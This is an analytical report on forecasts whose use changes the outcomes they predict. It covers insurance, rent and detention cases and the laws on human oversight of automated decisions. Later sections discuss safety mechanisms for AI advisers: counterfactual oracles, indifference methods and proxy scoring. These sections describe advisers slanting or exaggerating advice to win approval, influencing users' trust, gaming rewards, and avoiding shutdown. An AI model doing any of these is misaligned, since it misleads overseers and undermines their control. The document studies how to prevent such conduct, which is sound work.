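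Suppose a hospital gives a demanding cancer treatment to 200 patients. Half have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive the year. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive. A model trained on these records forecasts both figures correctly. The hospital then commits to withholding the treatment from anyone whose forecast is below 50%, to spare them the side effects. But without the treatment, only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive, so the policy causes 20 additional deaths.

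The model now looks better on a common test, which measures how often a patient who survived had a higher forecast than one who died, counting ties as half. The result rose from 0.60 before the commitment to 0.71 afterwards because withholding treatment widened the gap between the two groups. An auditor who used only this test would recommend keeping the model.

Another test, calibration, compares the forecast rates with the actual ones. It would reveal a change, because the model forecasts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survive, but it can't show the cause. The hospital might conclude that its patients have become sicker and retrain the model on the new records. The new model would forecast 20%, which is correct for patients who don't get the treatment, and the hospital would keep withholding the treatment.

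Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has been useless for making decisions, because using it has not changed the pattern of outcomes. A helpful model should normally make some of its own forecasts wrong, as in the earlier example where extra care halved patients' risk. To tell whether wrong forecasts reflect help or harm, the hospital needs to know what happens to similar patients who are treated differently. If a few doctors had overridden the cancer model and treated patients with fast-growing tumours, about 40% of those patients would have survived instead of 20%, and the hospital could have noticed the difference.

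## Cases in which advice became compulsory in practice

A health insurer, a rent-software company and the US immigration agency all formally allowed people to decline a system's recommendations. According to former staff, journalists and government lawyers, the two companies then made it harder to decline, and the agency changed what its system could recommend. In these cases people and firms exploited adherence to the recommendations for their own ends, and none of the cases shows an AI system seeking that adherence.

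Case reports can show that something happens, but not how often. One company firing staff for departing from an algorithm's forecasts is enough to show that advice can become binding in practice without a formal rule. But such cases usually become public because somebody leaks documents or sues, which is more likely when the advice has done harm, so a hospital that pressed its doctors to follow a good system would probably never make the news. Much of the detail in these reports also comes from one side of a dispute.

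### A target for nursing-home stays

nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide government-funded cover to older Americans. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth describes the tool as comparing each patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of 6 million patients, according to the medical publication The Hospitalist. It then gives an expected length of stay and a target discharge date.

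naviHealth turned forecasts of nursing-home stays into targets for its case managers. It told them to keep stays within 3% of the forecast length in 2022 and within 1% in 2023, according to documents obtained by the news site STAT. Those who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. One former case manager told STAT that she lost her job for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork.

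For a patient with a 20-day forecast, a 1% margin is about five hours. STAT's *Denied by AI* describes an overall target, so a case manager may have been able to offset a long stay with a short one, but the target would still have been very hard to meet by chance. Suppose she has 20 patients, each with a 20-day forecast, and the forecasts are right on average but individual stays vary with a standard deviation of five days. The total would then have a standard deviation of about 22 days, while the target allows a difference of only four. If she let every patient recover at their own pace, she would meet it about one time in seven. To meet it regularly, she would have to adjust stays to match the forecasts.

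Doctors who were supposed to check coverage decisions deferred to the algorithm even when staff argued that patients needed more time, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). Ross and Herman, the reporters behind the series, describe a patient named Walter, for whom the algorithm forecast 16.6 days of care. Two days before her insurer refused further payment, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure in asserting that she had recovered enough for her coverage to end. The forecast was therefore part of the argument for stopping payment, though the doctor might have reached the same conclusion without it. Patients could appeal, but only 0.2% of policyholders do, according to a lawsuit.

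UnitedHealth and naviHealth say that the tool is a guide and that they do not use it to decide coverage. The lawsuit also alleges that the company disciplined staff who departed from the forecasts. It cites STAT's reporting for this, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, so the lawsuit and STAT's reporting are not independent evidence.

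In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims and let two contract claims continue, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court must now settle whether the company kept that promise. It is debatable whether a doctor is making the decision if she signs every refusal but risks her job by departing from the forecast.

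The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) may produce better evidence. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents from November 2017 onward about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations. The order also cites a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase can't be attributed to the tool alone, because UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's services at the same time, and naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, which also provide post-hospital care.

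The order does not settle whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the central allegations and notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to name their experts.

In STAT's account, the model only forecast how long patients would stay. Managers set the objective that mattered by giving staff a target that turned the forecast into a limit. Shorter stays also cost an insurer less. There is no evidence that the forecasts changed because staff followed them, although they could have. If patients who needed 25 days went home after 20 because the forecast was 20, a model retrained on those records would forecast 20 days for similar patients. The lawsuit may never settle this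 point, because the order lets UnitedHealth withhold the model's data, rules and source code.

### Rent recommendations that were hard to refuse

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in August 2024, mainly because two of its products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, used confidential data from competing landlords. The department's amended complaint (Federal Register, 2025) also describes in unusual detail how a vendor can get landlords to follow its recommendations more often.

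Each morning, a property manager could accept the recommended rent for each type of apartment, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. She could accept all the recommendations at once, but she had to reject them one at a time and give a business reason for each. Preferring another price did not count. Her explanation typically went to a RealPage consultant, who could take a disagreement to her regional manager. One client complained that RealPage had almost "made it hard to do anything but" accept.

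The software could also accept recommendations automatically. The default limits were 3% a day and 8% a week, so the rent on a $2,000 apartment could rise by up to $60 in a day or $160 in a week without anyone's approval. Landlords could change the limits or turn the feature off. But RealPage's internal training described a plan to build enough trust that clients would eventually accept every recommendation. If a landlord didn't want automatic acceptance, consultants were to suggest turning it on with limits of 0%, so it accepted no changes. Then they only had to persuade the landlord to widen the limits.

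This resembles reliance-building, except that RealPage's staff planned it and carried it out through settings and sales conversations. The complaint's account of these tactics could be true even if the software did not choose recommendations to win the landlords' trust.

Clients who used RealPage's consultants also agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy, and to change their leasing agents' commissions to match. A property manager who wanted to lower the rent to fill her building faster would then have to argue against her employer's measure of success.

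Even so, landlords often departed from the recommendations. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it, and by that measure the national adherence rate for new leases was between 40% and 50% from January 2017 to June 2023. A wider measure gives a different impression:

| Distance from the recommended rent | On a $2,000 apartment | Share of final rents |
|---|---|---|
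| Within 1% | $20 | 40–50% |
| Within 2.5% | $50 | Nearly 60% |
| Within 5% | $100 | More than 85% |

The Justice Department argued that the wider figures show how much the recommendations influenced landlords. Those figures may overstate the influence, because a manager who knows the local market might have chosen a rent within 5% of the recommendation anyway. But after the manager chose a rent for a type of apartment, the software used competitors' data to set the prices of individual apartments, so it would have had some influence even on a landlord who overrode every recommendation.

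RealPage's system, unlike the other two, had a clear way for accepted recommendations to affect later ones. When competitors' rents rose, the software recommended an increase to keep pace, even if a building's own supply and demand were balanced. If a landlord accepted an increase and signed leases at the new rent, those leases became part of the data used for its neighbours' recommendations. The process also favoured increases. According to the complaint, the software could recommend a rent above the competitors' range but not below it.

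The 2025 settlement limits both RealPage's use of data and its pressure on landlords to accept recommendations. Under the terms in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage may not impede landlords from rejecting a recommended rent, or require or reward acceptance. Each landlord must set its own limits for automatic acceptance. With narrow exceptions, the software can't use competitors' confidential data when it generates a price, which largely prevents one landlord's accepted increase from affecting the next landlord's recommendation. The settlement also provides for a monitor to check compliance for three years. But a landlord can still choose very wide limits, and would then be bound to the recommendations as tightly as before.

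A judge had approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage by May 19, 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). WSOC-TV reported that RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing and that North Carolina's own case continued. In October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved separate settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants deny the allegations, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official site for those settlements (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The internal documents that the Justice Department quotes are strong evidence of what RealPage wanted its clients to do, but claims about how far its methods changed rents remain allegations.

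### When freedom to reject a price matters in law

Several Las Vegas hotels also licensed pricing software from a single vendor, and guests sued them for fixing prices. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the case in August 2025 (Bea, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, 2025). The licences did not require the hotels to adopt the recommended prices, so the hotels could still set prices by their own judgment (Inside Class Actions, *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026).

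RealPage's clients were formally free to reject prices too. A court that asked only whether a contract required acceptance would treat a hotel that can ignore a price in one click the same as a property manager who must write a justification and perhaps defend it to her boss. The Justice Department went further and treated these lesser obstacles as part of the problem. But its case also relied heavily on the shared confidential data, so the outcome doesn't show that making rejection difficult would be illegal by itself.

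The hotel ruling also has limits. On appeal, the guests dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another and challenged only the licences, according to Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*. Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, has since revived a similar case about Atlantic City casino-hotels that used the same software. It held that the guests had plausibly alleged a conspiracy, as Crowell & Moring's *Room Rate Roulette* reports, but the decision doesn't establish that the hotels conspired.

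Some states have their own rules. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that use competitors' data and have two or more users. One provision bans using or distributing such an algorithm while coercing someone else to adopt its recommended price. The ban applies even when the contract lets a business decline the price, if the vendor punishes it for declining. Courts will have to decide whether milder pressure counts, such as requiring a written reason for declining or calling a manager's supervisor.

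A 2025 New York law restricts landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses data from several owners. A landlord can break this law by following such a recommendation even if they were free to decline it.

### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it wants to deport, it often has to decide whether to detain that person while the case proceeds. From 2013, its officers used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment, which estimated whether the person was likely to abscond or endanger the public and could recommend detention or release. In June 2018, Rosenberg and Levinson reported for Reuters that ICE had removed the release recommendation in 2017 to fit the Trump administration's stricter policy. An ICE spokesman confirmed the change and said officers could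 still override the tool.

Officers therefore kept their formal power, but releasing someone became harder to defend. After the change, an officer who released a low-risk person could no longer point to the tool's recommendation. Albright suggested that a system's advice can shield bail judges from blame. ICE removed that protection for release but kept it for detention. It is less clear whether ICE also penalized officers who released people.

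The agency set the objective and changed the recommendations directly. It did not need the tool to learn anything from officers' compliance.

Between 2013 and June 2017, ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people the agency had classed as low risk. From then until September 2019, it released about 3%. These figures come from agency records that the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a public defence organization, used in a 2020 lawsuit, *Velesaca v. Decker*. In March 2020 a federal judge found that the plaintiffs would probably prove that the office had an unlawful policy of refusing release, and ordered the office to stop applying that policy while the case continued.

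The change to the tool may explain little of that decline. Officers told to detain nearly everyone would have done so whatever the tool recommended, and ICE may have changed the tool just to match decisions officers were already making. To separate the two effects, researchers would need offices that received only the new version of the tool or only the new policy.

In 2015, before the change, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, found that the tool was time-consuming and not effective in determining whom to release. Removing one of its recommendations did not improve its estimates of risk, but it let ICE continue to present detention as the outcome of an individual risk assessment, even for people whom the assessment had classed as low risk.

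## What laws say about following automated advice

ICE's officers could still release people after the agency changed its tool, so every detention was still formally a human decision. Some laws would accept that, but others require a real choice, and lawmakers have tried several ways to distinguish making one from merely signing off on the tool's advice.

### Public bodies in Britain must listen to exceptions

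When Parliament gives a British public body a choice, the body may not "fetter its discretion", which means closing its mind in advance to the facts of individual cases. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a company had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders costing roughly £20 each and wanted an investment grant for them. The government refused because its policy was to pay nothing for items under £25. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the refusal. Lord Reid accepted that a large authority may have a policy so precise that it is really a rule, as long as the authority will listen to anyone with something new to say.

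A public hospital could therefore adopt a policy of filling a care programme from an AI system's list, but it could not tell staff to ignore a patient who says the system's records about her are wrong.

Promising to follow someone else's advice is riskier. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing*, also from 1970, the housing minister refused permission to dig for sand and gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. A public body that promised to follow every recommendation of an AI system would probably lose in court for the same reason. But Parliament can authorize such an arrangement. The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it.

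The doctrine conflicts less than it seems to with the unbending commitments that some economic models favour. In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, a decision maker who approves reports just below her bar encourages advisers to exaggerate again. British law doesn't require public bodies to approve such reports. A public body could hold the adviser to a fixed bar and still hear an applicant who brings facts the adviser never had.

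### The duty to find out whether the advice is any good

A public body must also take reasonable steps to inform itself before it decides. This is called the Tameside duty, after a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils within a few months. The education secretary thought this was unreasonable, partly because teachers had threatened not to help, and ordered the council to carry out an earlier plan to replace the schools. He lost in the House of Lords because he had not established whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' help (Huq 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*).

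Huq argues that the same duty applies when officials rely on AI recommendations. An authority would have to look into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case, and the more it relied on the system, the more it would have to find out. Courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law whom Huq discusses, doubts that this standard is strict enough for decisions in which AI plays a significant part. Huq thinks the standard can work, because information about a system's reliability becomes more central to a rational decision as the authority relies on the system more.

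If courts accept Huq's argument, a binding commitment will be harder to defend the longer it lasts. An authority that always follows the advice relies on it as heavily as possible, so it needs the best evidence that the advice works, but it has no comparison cases to supply that evidence. A hold-out, meaning a set of cases decided without the advice, would help the authority show that it had made reasonable inquiries.

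### When a score counts as a decision

Neither doctrine binds private companies. In the EU, though, a bank or private hospital must comply with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented.

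Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an institution could say that it doesn't apply when a clerk signs whatever the computer recommends. The researcher Ben Wagner called this "quasi-automation" in 2019, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). European data protection authorities had already tried to prevent it with guidelines that require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the computer's output without any real influence on the result doesn't count.

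In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her only a general outline. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. Under SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have had to explain the score, because the lender didn't know how it was calculated and SCHUFA hadn't decided anything.

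The court relied on a German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The overall rate at which a bank follows scores could hide this. Suppose a bank refuses 98% of 1,000 applicants with poor scores but lends to only 70% of 9,000 applicants with good ones. It has followed the scores in about 73% of cases, which suggests considerable discretion, even though it refused almost everyone with a poor score.

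Under the ruling, a vendor that presses its customers to follow its scores more closely may become legally responsible for the decisions. That risk could discourage the kind of pressure RealPage's consultants put on landlords, at least for decisions about individuals. It could also encourage vendors to make their customers look more independent than they are.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber received an €825 million fine over automated decisions under Article 22. European data protection authorities plan a joint enforcement action on automated hiring in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

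### Britain's right to a human afterwards

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it. In most cases, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 no longer requires automated decisions to fit one of the three exceptions. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* described this change while the bill was before Parliament. Under the new Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026, an institution may make significant decisions automatically if it tells people about them and lets them make their case, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive information such as health records, so a hospital would have less freedom than a mobile phone company.

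British data law now allows many institutions to bind themselves to automated advice, provided people can appeal. How much this protects people depends on how many of them appeal. At the 0.2% rate alleged in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, 10,000 automated refusals would lead to 20 appeals, and those might not come from the people the system had treated worst.

The safeguards also stop applying once a decision has "meaningful human involvement", and Huq points out that this is true even when AI materially influences the result. An institution can therefore avoid Article 22C by adding a reviewer. If the reviewer approves a wrong decision in good faith, the person affected may have weaker rights than if there had been no reviewer. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" in detail, but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and it lets ministers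 make regulations about which kinds of involvement count.

A public authority must also satisfy the older doctrines. Even if it gives everyone the rights in Article 22C, it could fetter its discretion by refusing to consider exceptions when it first decides.

### A duty to make overriding possible

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers system design. Article 14 requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many tools for hiring, credit and public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on the system, particularly when it makes recommendations. Article 26 requires the institution using the system to choose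 overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

An outright ban on overrides would be hard to reconcile with these articles. But an institution would not violate them just because its staff never overrode the system, as long as they could.

Awareness is also a weak remedy for automation bias. Training did not prevent the bias in the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it.

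The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

### Colorado presumes that the advice mattered

In Europe the argument is usually about whether a human decided, but Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, starts from whether the AI affected the result. It covers automated technology that institutions use to "materially influence" consequential decisions (Colorado General Assembly), including those about jobs, loans and housing. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

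An employer could easily claim that a score made no difference, so the state's attorney general adopted rules in November 2026 that reverse the burden of proof. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Under Rule 6.2, if an employer reviews a system's ranking, score, classification or recommendation for a candidate before or while deciding, the law presumes that the output materially influenced the decision.

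Rule 6.3 gives the example of a hiring manager who interviews every candidate, reads their work samples and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of this review. A manager who hires the top-scoring candidate without looking at anything else cannot rebut it. Relevant evidence includes whether the decision maker independently analysed substantial information besides the AI output and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so.

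Losing this argument doesn't make the decision illegal. Colorado lets an employer follow the tool's advice every time, but an employer that does so must explain the tool's role to a rejected candidate within 30 days. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer must complete it within 45 days without help from AI.

The rules also count a decision against the output as evidence of independence. That is reasonable for one decision, but an employer could create this evidence by telling recruiters to reject one recommendation in 50. If those cases were picked at random, they would form something close to a hold-out, but they would show nothing about the recruiters' judgment. Frequent overrides don't show good judgment either, because people often reject correct advice.

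An August draft of the rules offered two versions of the test, one easier for employers to meet, according to Byte Back (2026). Ogletree Deakins (2026) reported that the draft let an employer rebut the presumption if the reviewer had recorded a judgment before seeing the output. Businesses objected to the presumption itself. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) urged the state to narrow it to match the statute in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

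The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

### California requires someone to corroborate

California's privacy regulations, which also take effect for automated decisions on 1 January 2027, cover fewer systems. They apply when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

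SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. It takes effect in July 2027. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, and may not use the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it misleading. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), once someone shows that an employer used such a system to discipline a worker, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is $500 for each violation.

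The reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data the system used. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner sat idle for three hours. A manager could check the scanner's log, see the three idle hours and approve the dismissal without learning that the scanner was broken. An earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis, but the enacted version doesn't.

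### Four tests of a real choice

The table compares what these laws require of the person who reviews the advice. The GDPR row uses the data protection authorities' guidelines.

| Law | Authority | Time | Information | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Can change the decision | No requirement | All relevant data | Must have real influence on the result |
| AI Act | Can disregard or reverse the output | No requirement | The system's limits and how to read its output | Aware of automation bias |
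| Colorado's rules | Can conduct their own review | As much as is reasonably necessary | Substantial information besides the output | Independent review or analysis |
| California's privacy regulations | Can make or change the decision | No requirement | The output and other relevant information | Decision rests on the reviewer's analysis |
| SB 947 | Can block use of the output | No requirement | The system's data or other evidence | No requirement |

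Authority to reject the advice is the easiest to check, since it is usually written into a job description or policy, but it is also the least informative. The radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions, the judges in Kentucky and ICE's officers all had that authority.

Review time is also easy to measure, and most of these laws probably give it too little attention. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes for each answer and approved most of the wrong ones. If a recruiter needs ten minutes to read an application properly, she needs 33 hours to read 200, so an employer that allows her one afternoon can't claim that she read them all properly.

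Information matters most when it comes from outside the system, as it seems to have for the better bail judges. A doctor who sees only the risk score and the records behind it can catch a calculation error, but she can't discover what the records leave out.

Independence is the hardest to prove because a reviewer who has already seen a recommendation can't easily tell how much it affected her. Colorado's August draft dealt with this most directly by giving weight to a judgment the reviewer had recorded before seeing the recommendation.

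None of the requirements in the table covers what a reviewer risks by disagreeing. Even with enough authority, time and information, naviHealth's case managers could still have feared losing their jobs if they missed the target. The RealPage settlement, by contrast, bans the company from requiring or rewarding acceptance of its recommendations.

Colorado's older privacy rules suggest a less binary approach. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* divide processing into three grades: solely automated, human reviewed and human involved. If a person looks at the output without seriously considering it, the processing counts only as human reviewed. An institution would therefore gain less by adding a nominal reviewer than it would under a law with a single threshold.

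### Can required oversight make things worse?

Ben Green thinks that laws like these can do harm even when institutions obey them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most of them depend on people to oversee algorithms, which people do badly. If reviewers can't reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, requiring a review reassures the public without correcting the algorithm, so a government can adopt a flawed system that people might otherwise have rejected. The reviewer may also take the blame for errors that the system's designers caused.

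The US government's 2025 policy on AI requires extra safeguards when a system's output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Froude (2026) reports in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that the Department of Homeland Security decided several of its tools fell outside this definition because staff don't fully rely on their output. One is a set of surveillance towers that detect people and alert border agents. Froude, who works for the advocacy group Democracy Forward, objects that the agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. Human review removes the extra safeguards in this case, much as a meaningful reviewer does under Article 22C.

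Green proposes moving the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could review and reject the plan.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights accepted much of this diagnosis in September 2026 but kept human review as part of the remedy. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee as writing that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that they need permission and enough time to act on that view.

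By itself, a stricter definition of oversight is only a partial answer to Green. It excludes rubber-stamping but doesn't make people better at spotting errors, and the experienced mammogram readers whom AI misled would probably have met it. The committee's other recommendations come closer to his proposal. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses, and Crick reports that the committee also wants high-risk systems to need approval before use. The government's deadline for responding has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

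## Ways to keep adoption discretionary, and what supports each

A law can give a reviewer enough time and authority, but this does not change what the adviser gains when the reviewer agrees with it. An institution that wants to stay free to decline can also change how it rewards the adviser, test the advice on random cases, limit its commitments, and make declining easy. These measures remove different incentives, and some work against each other.

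### Scoring answers that nobody reads

The hospital's forecasts went wrong because acting on them changed the risks they described. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, avoid this by rewarding an adviser only for answers that nobody reads. The system occasionally hides an answer at random, waits for the outcome and sets the adviser's reward with a proper scoring rule. When people do read the answer, the adviser gets no reward, whatever they do with it.

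Suppose the hospital hides 5% of its forecasts and gives those patients no extra care. One patient's risk is 0.7 without the extra care and 0.2 with it. The adviser's best report is now 0.7, because only hidden forecasts are scored. The hospital can follow the other 95% as strictly or loosely as it likes without changing this.

The forecast describes what would happen without the advice, which may not be what the hospital wants to know. If doctors deciding alone would give extra care to half of such patients, the average risk in the unread cases is 0.45. A hospital that gives extra care only to patients above 0.6 would withhold it from someone who needs it. To learn the risk without extra care, 0.7, the hospital has to withhold that care in the unread cases, which harms some of those patients.

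The argument is a proof that holds however capable the adviser is, as long as the adviser can't tamper with the automatic scoring. Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company that would have made 6 with no forecast made 7.8 if the network publicly forecast 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones, because it was still predicting what profits would be if nobody read the forecast.

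The hospital must also never ask the system about the same patient again after hiding an answer. If a doctor reruns the system and reads the new answer, the patient gets the care after all, and an adviser that predicted the rerun would have forecast 0.2. Using two advisers on the same patient creates the same problem unless the hospital hides both answers together. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that safety depends on how the trained model internally represents the world in which nobody reads its answer, and that developers can't yet control this representation.

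*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the system's planning model. No real patient would go without advice, but the forecasts would depend on how well that model represents ordinary care.

### Making the adviser indifferent

An adviser's reward may still depend on whether the hospital renews its contract. Indifference methods adjust the reward so that the adviser gains nothing by influencing a particular event. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) uses the example of a robot at a concert. The robot's job is to give wristbands to adults at the door, but it later earns rewards for serving drinks to people who wear them, so it gives everyone a wristband.

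One solution is to reward each drink according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. Another makes the drinks reward depend only on the ID checks that a human does on a random 1% of people. A third adds a correction when the robot moves from the door to the bar, which cancels whatever it gained by handing out extra wristbands. The paper proves that each method works in its model, including for a robot far more capable than the people in charge of it.

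The correction could apply to a contract renewal. In the earlier extension of Oberman's model, an adviser lost approval worth 15.2 if the hospital did not renew. If its training reward included an extra 15.2 whenever the hospital did not renew, the adviser would gain nothing by slanting its advice before the review. This is easy to do when the reward is a number in a training program, but it would be much harder to justify paying a vendor the full profit on a contract that the hospital has dropped.

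Whether a compensating reward makes an adviser indifferent to adoption depends on the reward's size and timing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version for a system with an off switch, in which the system receives the reward it would expect once it reached the point of shutdown. The system may still avoid that point if doing so brings even a slight benefit. An indifferent adviser also has no reason to preserve the reward rule that keeps it indifferent.

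A hospital could train an AI system to give advice without rewarding it for changing how much doctors trust that advice. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes how to train a system only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through some sensitive part of the world, such as people's opinions. The hospital would score each recommendation as if the doctors' trust had stayed where a standard recommendation would have left it. The paper proves that this removes the incentive to influence trust, but the advice can still change trust as a side effect. Beyond a single step, experiments generally can't separate the effects that pass through trust from the rest, so the hospital would have to rely on a causal model of how its doctors come to trust advice.

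### Scoring advice against evidence it cannot change

A hospital can also pay for forecasts of something already settled. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023), a decision maker has independent evidence about one of her options. She asks advisers to forecast what that evidence shows, scores them against it, and then takes whichever option looks best. She never has to choose a worse option at random to keep the advisers honest.

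In the earlier example, the two treatments work with probability 0.5 and 0.25. Suppose an independent test is positive two-thirds of the time for a treatment that will work and one-third of the time for one that won't. An honest adviser forecasts a positive result with probability 0.5 for the better treatment and about 0.42 for the other. Understating the better treatment's chances no longer helps the adviser, because the hospital's choice cannot change the test result.

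The noisy test weakens the penalty for lying, though. Under squared error, the penalty for a misreport is only a ninth of what it would be if the hospital scored the real outcome. In the earlier approval example, an adviser that valued approval at 0.04 could gain by exaggerating by up to 0.2. With the noisy test, that limit rises to 0.6.

In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, advisers trained this way did about as well as a statistical model that had all of their information. If the decision maker has no evidence of her own, she can give one adviser a share of the profit in return for its evidence, or reward two advisers for agreeing with each other. Both methods fail if the advisers collude.

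Evidence that looks independent of an adviser may be influenced by its advice. For example, an adviser's notes on a patient could affect how doctors record her diagnosis, which the hospital then uses to score the adviser. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, calls this leakage and measures it by how far a report can shift the probabilities of the evidence used to set the adviser's payment. Suppose that evidence can change the payment by at most 1, and honest advice earns 0.10 more than the best lie. Della Penna proves that with leakage of 2%, the adviser can recover at most 0.04 of that difference by influencing the evidence. The adviser still does better by being honest if its own interest in the decision is worth less than the remaining 0.06.

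With leakage of 6%, the adviser could recover 0.12 and might gain more by lying than by being honest. Raising the payments would not help, because it would also raise the reward for influencing the evidence. Basing a random half of the payments on independent evidence would cut the leakage to 3%. The adviser would then gain more by being honest, provided its interest in the decision is below 0.04.

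### Approval judged in advance

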